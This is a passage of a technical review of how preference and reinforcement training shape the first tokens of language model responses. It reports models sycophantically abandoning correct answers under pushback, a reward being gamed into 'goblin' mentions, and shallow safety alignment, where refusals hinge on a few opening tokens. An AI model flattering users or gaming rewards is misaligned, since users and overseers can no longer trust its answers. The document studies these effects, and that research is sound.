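Suppose the reference model uses one opening 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second earns 0.2 more reward. The optimal policy uses both equally often when the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.2 / log 9, or about 0.091. It favours the first opening above that value and the second below it. At β = 0.05, it uses the second about six times as often as the first.

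*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this, but it uses a different definition of mode collapse. It proves that the same optimum gives some probability to every option that the reference model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ also meets this condition, and nobody will ever see it. The definition used by GX-Chen and colleagues is more useful for openings.

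They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up outputting only one of the numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which the base model already preferred.

This is more collapse than the formula predicts, unless the base model was already extremely lopsided. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's proportions, so the formula doesn't predict that some runs will settle on the less likely number. The extra collapse presumably arises because training reinforces the responses it happens to sample. Whichever number comes up more often early on is reinforced more, and with a small β, only a weak penalty pulls the proportions back toward the base model's. This explanation is plausible but not established.

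*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way that training can, in practice, produce a narrower mix of answers than the ideal. If a network can't represent the ideal mix exactly and β is small enough, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs any departure from the base model, so training tends towards a few reliably valid answers. This probably isn't what happened with the two numbers, because the same network learned a nearly even mix in many runs after GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward.

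The change follows from the ratio formula. Among responses above a quality threshold, rarer ones get a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer they are than a common good response, so that all responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. On creative requests to Qwen3-1.7B, the better version of this method produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard methods. It also scored higher on a separate reward model, but a measure of variety in meaning hardly changed.

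*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes mode collapse to the objective, and argues that poor exploration and weak regularisation are only part of the explanation. If that's right, developers can't expect better optimisation to produce variety and have to include it in the reward.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

The formula explains how a gap in reward grows, but not where the gap comes from. One possible cause is that people like text that reads the way they expect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and links it to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better.

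They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels when comparing two responses. Dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α/β. The optimum already contains one factor of π_ref, so the two combine:

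π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution much as a lower sampling temperature would. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, for example, γ is 3. Two equally good openings that the reference model uses 60% and 40% of the time end up at 77% and 23%. If they start at 90% and 10%, they end up at 99.9% and 0.1%. An unbiased reward would have left both pairs unchanged.

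Openings seem especially exposed to this bias towards familiar text. Many ways of starting an answer are about equally good, so familiarity often decides which one is preferred.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with the same correctness rating, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

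The 0.57 estimate of α shouldn't be used in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues based it on the average log-probability per token and one dataset's rating scale, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response and the reward model's own scale. The estimate is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't measure how much sharpening a real training run produces. Even among equally correct responses, the more predictable ones may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would be right to reward that. The ratings also cover whole responses, so the study can't show how much of the bias applies to the first few words.

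Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because such a reward accurately records what raters prefer. The paper's own experiments were on imitation training, which could leave outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. That fits the earlier finding that different lines of Olmo 3 lost their variety at different stages.

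### Why raters might reward praise and apology

A preference for familiar text would explain why a model settles on some opening, but not why so many stock openings flatter the user or apologise. The usual explanation is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

In a classic Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, partly by telling them that a correct answer didn't seem right. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then, when challenged, apologised for the error and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

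They then looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons of responses. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those labels to predict which response people chose. Any one feature shifted the chance that people preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. A 6-point shift from an even split is slightly larger than the one in the worked example, where the preference was 55 to 45.

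The evidence that training amplified this preference was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when Sharma, Tong and colleagues sampled several answers and kept the one the same preference model scored highest. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition that accounts for results going both ways. For any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the change in its frequency at the optimum is proportional to

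p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

where p is how often the model shows the behaviour before this training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses with and without it. The behaviour could just as well be "begins with an apology". The formula then says that training increases apologies exactly when apologetic responses have the higher average, and that it has little to work with if the model almost never or almost always apologises already.

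The reward gap comes only from comparisons in which one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, and raters can prefer the behaviour in most of these while its average reward is still lower. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the response with praise 60% of the time, and in the tenth pair they choose it 1% of the time because the praise is absurd. Raters prefer praise in 54% of comparisons overall. But the sign of the average reward gap here depends on the average log-odds, which is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so under gentle optimisation, training would make praise rarer. Because a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences, it matters a lot whether raters ever see praise where it is plainly out of place.

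Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's view, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the responses. Praise seems a natural example, because the rater would be the one receiving the compliment, but the conjecture is so far untested.

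They also used publicly available reward models to score answers to questions in which the user pushed a wrong belief. For each question they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers did so for roughly 30% to 40%. Choosing the best-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

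Apologies may appeal to users in themselves. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates wrote between December 2022 and January 2024. They predicted how much a student used ChatGPT each week from what happened the week before. Apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor, with a coefficient of 30.75. The second strongest, at 17.52, was asking for help with applying a theory.

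This study is observational, so it can't show that apologies brought students back. A student who works through a long problem gives ChatGPT more chances to make mistakes and apologise, and may return next week because the course isn't over. Ammari and colleagues also counted a turn as an apology if ChatGPT admitted an error and corrected it, so students may have valued the correction rather than the apology. The transcripts suggest this too, since students gave up when ChatGPT kept apologising without fixing the problem. But if a developer trained a model on return visits, the training could reward the apology along with the correction.

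The most recent check suggests that the rater explanation is weaker than commonly thought. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), used a model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets validated the user. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

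| Dataset | Who judged | Equally validating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 39.6% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | 51.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5% |

Much of the preference appeared where agreeing was appropriate, for example when the user's factual claim was true. Where the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena but −2.3% in Community Alignment.

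Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account in which people generally prefer agreement and models learn to flatter from them. That seems right, but a weak preference could still have a strong effect, because a small β amplifies small gaps in reward. A model could also learn to agree in general from many examples where agreement was deserved. None of these datasets isolates praise or apology in the first few words, so we can only infer their role in stock openings from agreement in whole responses.

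Rewards can come from human raters or from language models that grade responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with versions trained on criteria that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, the version trained to emphasise the values showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the others. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that such criteria can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often they do.

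### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

The best-documented case of a verbal habit that came from a designed reward of this kind involves a recurring word rather than an opening. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit from reward to output in detail that developers rarely publish.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody was very worried at that point.

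Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

The instruction alone might account for some of that, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI had rewarded playfulness, and creature metaphors were apparently a reliable way to score well, though presumably no one had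 intended that.

The goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the conversations where it was rewarded to the others.

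OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, some of its outputs go into the example answers for later imitation training, and the next model learns the tic from those. A search of GPT-5.5's imitation data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

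Under the optimum formula, each round of training multiplies the odds of a habit by exp(gap / β). If the model's outputs help to form the next reference model, the next round starts from those higher odds. With β at 0.05, a reward gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 each round. After five rounds, a phrase that began in 1% of responses would appear in about 7%.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered out training data containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

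OpenAI's 76.2% figure gives the direction of the reward's preference but not its size, and the evidence for transfer is only that two trends rose together. The cleanest test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins disappeared, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Still, the separate findings fit together well, and the mechanism doesn't depend on where in a response the words appear. A reward for warmth could therefore plausibly make "Great question" more common, as the reward for playfulness did with mentions of goblins.

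When responses with and without a habit earn equal reward, the optimum keeps the habit at the reference model's level. Removing the reward for a habit therefore stops it from growing but doesn't reverse it. To make it less common, a developer also has to clean the next model's training data or reward the alternatives.

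## Why safety training changes mostly the first few tokens

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It could do this by making the model more likely to open with a refusal, or by changing what the model writes after any opening, including a helpful one. In the models researchers have examined, the predictions for the first few tokens changed a lot and the later ones changed much less. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) named this pattern shallow safety alignment, and most later work on the subject starts from that paper.

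### A base model needs only a refusing opening

Qi and colleagues compared two open base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the chat versions Meta and Google trained from them. They tested the models using requests from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

The chat models began almost every response with a stock refusal. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

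Qi and colleagues then started the responses of the base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 rated harmful.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

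With no supplied opening, the chat versions scored 0% and 2.1%. A five-word opening therefore made a base model about as safe, on this measure, as one with a developer's full safety training. This is plausible because base models are trained on a lot of text in which someone declines to do something, and instructions for doing it rarely follow.

The experiment shows that a developer could make a model look safe by changing only its first few predictions. To find out whether real safety training has mainly this effect, Qi and colleagues gave each base model and its chat version the same harmful answers, written by another model, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did. Refusals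 therefore become less reliable when a response doesn't begin the way the model was trained to begin.

"Shallow" describes the change per token, but smaller changes to many later tokens can add up to a larger total. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a similar divergence curve for Llama 3.1 8B, falling from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. Assuming natural logarithms, raising one token's probability from 20% to 66% gives a divergence of 0.5, so the later change is not negligible. At that level, 100 tokens would total 50 nats, compared with 9 for five tokens at 1.8. Qi and colleagues write that most of the divergence "budget" goes to the first few tokens, but that need not be true of a long response. The later changes may also have little to do with safety.

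### Why the later tokens teach the model little

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training rarely teaches a model what to do partway through a harmful answer. In imitation training, the model learns from example refusals written by people, who wouldn't naturally write half a harmful answer before refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always begins by refusing, it rarely starts a harmful answer, so it rarely loses reward for continuing one.

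One of the Llama refusals in the paper is 325 tokens long, and imitation training scores every token. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of those tokens could still have little effect. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, and a model learns little from tokens it already predicts well.

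The arithmetic is short. Before each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

Imitation training raises the log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the example. Its gradient with respect to that token's own logit is

∂ log p(v) / ∂z_v = 1 − p(v)

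Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The gradient on that word's logit is 0.98, so training raises the logit strongly. If the model gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, about a hundredth as large. The gradients on the other logits are negative and their sizes add up to the same amount, so they shrink as well.

Lyu and colleagues extend this from the logits to the model's weights. Their main tool is the softmax Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. They assume that, beyond some position in the response, the base model gives every next token in the training text a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The proof then has three steps:

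1. The squared entries of the Jacobian at those positions add up to less than 2ε. When one token is nearly certain, a small change in the logits barely moves any probability.
2. If the logits' sensitivity to the weights is at most C, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is less than C√(2ε). The later tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient of imitation training or DPO.
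3. An update driven mostly by the early tokens leaves the later predictions almost as certain as before, so the next update is also small there. With a low enough learning rate, this holds over any fixed number of updates.

DPO trains on a harmful answer as well as a refusal, because it compares the two. The assumption applies to both, so the later tokens of the harmful answer also contribute little.

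### How predictable the later tokens really are

Near-certainty is a strong assumption for ordinary prose. Lyu and colleagues checked it on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, using the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They accept that this result supports only a "soft" version of the assumption.

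At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the logit is 0.5, about half of what the surprising first word received. The theorem's limit of 2ε adds information only when ε is below 0.125, because the squared entries of a softmax Jacobian never add up to more than 0.25. The limit is therefore informative only for tokens with a probability above 87.5%, and the average later token is well below that.

The idea behind the theorem can survive in another form, because what matters over a whole training set is the average gradient. After a given stretch of text, the average gradient on a token's logit is

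q(v) − p(v)

where q(v) is how often the token comes next in the training examples and p(v) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose half of the example refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5. Every example pushes one logit up by 0.5 and the other down by 0.5, but across the examples the pushes cancel. Neither word is anywhere near certain, and there is still nothing to learn.

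At the opening, the pushes from different training examples add up. Nearly all the example refusals may begin with the same few words, which the base model rarely uses in response to a harmful request, so q is close to 1 and p is close to 0. On this account, training changes the predictions for later tokens little when the base model's predictions already match the training text on average, even if it can't guess the exact word. An average probability of 0.5 is compatible with a good match or a poor one, so Lyu and colleagues' measurement doesn't show how good the match is.

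### When the opening settles the reward

Reinforcement learning has no example text to match, so it needs a separate argument. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives one for training that minimises a harm score and penalises divergence from the base model. The expected harm after each token is the average over all the ways the response might continue. Young proves that the gradient at a position is the covariance between this expected harm and the gradient of the token's log-probability. If the choice of token doesn't change the expected harm, the covariance is zero and training does not favour one token over another.

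With only two options, A and B, the effect of A's logit on expected harm is simple:

p(1 − p) · (h_A − h_B)

where p is the probability of A, and h_A and h_B are the expected harm after each option. Say a model begins with a refusing opening half the time, after which 2% of responses are harmful, and with a helpful opening otherwise, after which 90% are. The gradient is 0.25 × (0.02 − 0.90) = −0.22, so training raises the refusing opening. If the model later chooses between "help" and "assist" and the expected harm is 2% either way, the gradient is zero.

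The training signal shrinks as training succeeds because of the factor p(1 − p), which also appears in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy. Once the model picks the refusing opening 99% of the time, the gradient at the opening is only about −0.009.

The formula for the optimal policy also implies that when the reward depends only on the opening, the trained model continues from any given opening, whether helpful or refusing, just as the base model would. This fits the curve that Qi and colleagues measured on harmful answers.

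Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, but this is too strong for real responses because it requires the first few tokens to completely determine whether a response is harmful. After "I apologize", the two base models in the table still gave harmful responses about 14% of the time, so later tokens also affected harm. For such cases, Young proves the more realistic result that the gradient is small wherever a token has little influence on harm. The paper is entirely theoretical, so how small the gradient is in a real training run remains open.

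A model uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the opening can also change later predictions. Young shows that these accidental changes are unrelated to harm once the response's harmfulness is settled. A divergence of 0.5 late in the curve could be a side effect, so it isn't evidence that safety training targeted those later tokens.

### The incomplete-learning account

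Bach and colleagues agree that the gradient concentrates on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms of the training loss. But they also attribute the same curve to a second cause, signal decay. Later predictions depend on a longer context, which they think dilutes the training signal as it passes through the model. As a result, safety training only partly changes the later predictions.

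If Lyu and colleagues are right, the later tokens of a refusal get little gradient because the base model already handles them. Bach and colleagues' account implies that there is still more to learn about those tokens, but the training signal is too weak for the model to learn it.

Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by counting "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards. In harmless contexts the counts were 30 and 25. Most of the frequent base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

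These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of some tokens, it must lower that of others, and the lowered ones are base-favoured by definition. A high count may only mean that training changed a lot at that position, which would explain why the counts are highest at the start, where the safety training was strongest. Bach and colleagues instead attribute the high early counts to competition between the two models' preferences. They also say they compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

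Signal decay has less support. During training, a transformer predicts every position in parallel, and the error at each position passes back through the same number of layers. It doesn't have to pass back through a chain of earlier predictions, as it would in older recurrent networks. Later predictions can also change with suitable training text. Qi and colleagues raised the divergence deep into harmful answers by training on examples designed for that purpose. The simpler explanation, that ordinary training text gives the model little to learn at later tokens, seems better supported, although decay could still contribute.

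### Whether this is specific to safety

Much of the pattern appears in training unrelated to refusals. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found it before Qi and colleagues did. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, they took chat models' answers to 1,000 varied instructions and checked how the base model ranked each token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The two models diverged less as the answer went on, and from about the fifth token the chat model's choice was, on average, within the base model's top five. The tokens that shifted most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals.

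Preference training on general requests gives a similar curve. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025; the first author is a different Qi) compared a Llama 3 model trained with DPO against its reference model on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The divergence was again high early and low later. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on truncated responses. The win rates below are based on GPT-4o's judgements and adjusted for length.

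| Part of each response used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.45% |
| First 25% | 21.13% |
| First 33% | 23.51% |
| First 40% | 24.85% |
| First 50% | 25.19% |
| All of it | 24.90% |

Including the second half of each response in training added no measurable benefit, but training on the first quarter alone was no better than skipping the training. A quarter of a typical answer is far more than five tokens, so the useful information in general preference data is much less concentrated at the start than it is in refusals, where a few words nearly settle whether the response is harmful. This heavy concentration in the first few words is probably particular to safety.

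Reward models trained on only the first half of human-written responses were also about as accurate as those trained on the full responses (70.56% versus 70.08%), so the effect isn't limited to text written by language models.

Even training on ordinary text can change a model's predictions most at the first few tokens. This happened when Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, trained LLaMA-2 on 18 medical textbooks, with no requests or refusals involved. At those tokens, predictions improved on the textbooks but got considerably worse on general web pages, because the model now assigned medical text a higher probability from the first word.

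Zhang, Li and Wu then put a sentence before each training passage that introduced it as an excerpt from a medical textbook, and didn't score the model on that sentence. After this training, the model's predictions on web pages barely changed at any position. A random string of letters and digits in place of the sentence worked too. The early change was therefore mostly the model learning to expect medical text from the first word, which it didn't need to learn when something else already marked the text as medical. A refusing opening seems to work similarly, by marking the response as a refusal.

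The textbooks differ from refusals in that training on them also improved predictions more than 100 tokens into a passage. The improvement was the same with or without the added sentence, and presumably came from facts the model didn't know. Training on any text with a predictable ending should change mostly the early predictions, but text that keeps adding new information changes later ones too. This is further evidence against a general decay of the signal, which would have weakened the later improvement.

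The base model's uncertainty seems to matter more than a token's position. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base and chat models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo families disagree more often when the base model is less certain. This roughly fits the 1 − p formula, though two models also have more room to differ when one is uncertain.

Diffusion language models can fill in the words of a response in any order, so the first words they generate need not be the first words of the text. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of one such model, LLaDA, with two trained versions on 150 harmful prompts. They filled in the answers from left to right, in random order, and in order of the model's confidence. In every case, the divergence between the base and trained versions was highest in the earliest steps and soon fell. It depended on how much of the response was already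 filled in, regardless of where those words were.

Models that reason in writing can follow a different pattern. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) finds that disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base model falls and stays low, whereas disagreement between a reasoning model and a chat model tends to rise again at the start of each new sentence. The example compares a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, so size may explain some of the disagreement. But reasoning can also change direction at each new sentence, and the earlier words may do little to determine the new direction.

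Safety training can also shift where in the response the change occurs. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment before deciding whether a request was safe, and the divergence spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general requests. The first few tokens change most when they determine the rest of the response, and developers can partly control whether they do.

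## Reasoning preambles that switch a model into a different way of working

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also mainly change the first few tokens of a response. The effect of an opening is easier to measure here than with refusals because a program can check the final answer. Wang and colleagues raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 42% to 78% by supplying just two tokens. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

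### Finding an opening without knowing the answers

Wang and colleagues looked for openings that the base model already had a fair chance of writing, and chose among them by how far the model's answers then agreed with each other:

1. They averaged the probability of each candidate over 100 training problems and kept the 20 most likely openings of up to two tokens.
2. They had the model continue each opening 16 times on each of 30 problems, and collected the final answers.
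3. They dropped any opening that left the answer missing much more often than usual, then chose the one whose answers had the lowest entropy.

The entropy of Olmo's answers averaged 1.46 bits with no supplied opening and 0.44 bits with the chosen one. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also scored 500 openings against the correct answers. The chosen opening ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best.

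For Olmo, the chosen opening was a full stop, which only finishes the last sentence of the prompt, then a blank line and "Okay". For Qwen3-14B it was "Alright" and a comma, which raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, the same as reinforcement learning. The openings were less reliable in programming, where Olmo went from 50% to 70% on one test but Qwen3-14B fell from 86% to 83%.

An unusual start isn't enough to produce the gain. Five pairs of random tokens gave Olmo between 27% and 42%. An automatic optimiser that could see the correct answers came up with "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which sounds like better advice than "Okay" but only reached 67%. (This was a single run of the optimiser.)

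A blank line alone produced much of the effect, giving 77%, because Olmo follows it with "Okay" 95% of the time. A single line break gave 26%, well below the 42% with no supplied opening, because the model tends to continue with "Answer" or "Problem".

The model does quite different things after different openings:

| Supplied opening | Correct | Median length in tokens | Responses with a checking phrase |
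|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 740 | 49% |
| Blank line, "Okay" | 76.9% | 1,488 | 97% |
| Blank line, "To" | 56.7% | 368 | 5% |
| Blank line, "Answer" | 17.2% | 5 | 1% |
| Line break, "Problem" | 6.3% | 722 | 16% |

The contrast between "Okay" and "Answer" in the earlier square-root example holds across many problems. When its response begins with "To", Olmo writes a short textbook solution. In one response that began with "Problem", it restated the task and listed the steps for solving it but never carried them out.

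Opening with "Okay" made a single attempt by Olmo more likely to succeed, but this doesn't mean it gave the model a new ability. With no supplied opening, the base model already found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94.0% of the problems, and the opening raised that only to 95.4%.

### Whether the gain is just extra length

The opening also raised the average response from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the added length alone does not seem to explain the better results. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those after "Okay", and those responses scored worse than responses with no supplied opening. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at a fixed length and counted only the answers given by then, the opening helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

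In the third comparison, Wang and colleagues used the extra tokens to sample several responses without the opening, then took the most common answer. Olmo needed nine responses and 6.7 times as many tokens to match a single response that began with "Okay".

The opening could still work partly by making the response longer, since checking an answer takes words, but the added words have to be of the right kind.

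### Training makes the opening more common

The base model's responses suggest why reinforcement learning would favour this opening. Without help, Olmo began 29% of its responses with a blank line. Of those responses, 72% were correct, compared with 29% of the others. On the 340 problems where Olmo used both kinds of opening, the gap was 47 points. This second comparison is close to an experiment because it holds the problem fixed, whereas easier problems might account for some of the overall gap.

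Wang and colleagues then trained both base models on mathematics for 300 steps with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They didn't penalise departures from the base model. Training raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. The trained models diverged most from their base models at the first two tokens, and only slightly after that.

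To see whether the opening accounted for the improvement in Olmo, they took the opening from one model and the continuation from the other:

| Opening from | Continuation from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The base model does at least as well as the trained model when given the trained model's opening, so training seems to have affected accuracy mainly by changing how often the model uses that opening.

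The second row is more surprising because the trained model does hardly better than the base model when it continues from a base model's opening. It doesn't seem to return to its more careful style, which would mean that the opening has a fairly strong influence on what follows. The row may overstate this influence, though, because "opening" here meant everything up to two tokens past the first blank line. Some base responses had probably given a final answer by then, which left the trained model little to improve.

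Wang and colleagues also made the opening common without reinforcement learning. They edited one weight matrix in the model's last layer until the model gave the opening a probability of about 95% on a few mathematics prompts, while limiting the effect on ordinary text. Accuracy rose nearly as much as when they supplied the opening directly.

The trained habit depended on the wording of the prompt. Under the prompt used in its training, the released reinforcement-trained Olmo gained 0.3 points from a supplied opening, presumably because it already started that way. Under a different prompt for the same problems, the opening raised its score from 52.8% to 77.5%, and that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 92.4%. Reinforcement learning had taught these models when to start reasoning carefully, but the cue they learned seems to have been the training prompt more than the presence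 of a mathematics problem.

### How "Chicken" became a reasoning preamble

"Okay" has no mathematical content, so its effect presumably comes from the model's training text. Developers often end a base model's training with a stage called mid-training, which uses more carefully selected text. Olmo's mid-training text includes worked solutions that other models wrote while reasoning aloud, and 83% of these solutions open with "Okay".

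A correlation like that doesn't show what causes what, so Wang and colleagues changed the text and trained the model again. They made three versions of a 10-billion-token sample and trained the same starting model on each, with the documents in the same order:

- The original text.
- A renamed version, in which "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere.
- A redirected version, which also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers.

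The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after each supplied opening, with a blank line before the word.

| Supplied opening | Original | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

When the model had seen only the original text, "Chicken" led it to write a problem about boxes of chicken nuggets instead of solving the factoring problem it was given. After seeing the renamed text, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression", then solved the problem and checked its answer. In other contexts, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food. After the model had seen the redirected text, "Okay" led it to write a new question instead of solving the given one.

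Accuracy in this table is low because the sample was a tenth of the usual 100 billion tokens. With the full sample, renaming raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%, slightly above the 75.1% after "Okay".

Renaming alone made the model almost never write "Okay" unprompted. The word's probability after a blank line fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. But the model still reasoned well when the experimenters supplied the word. The link between "Okay" and reasoning existed before mid-training, and removing later examples didn't erase it. Only the redirected text did, by training the model to continue "Okay" differently. A developer who wants to break a link between an opening and a behaviour may likewise have to train a different continuation, rather than just make the opening rare.

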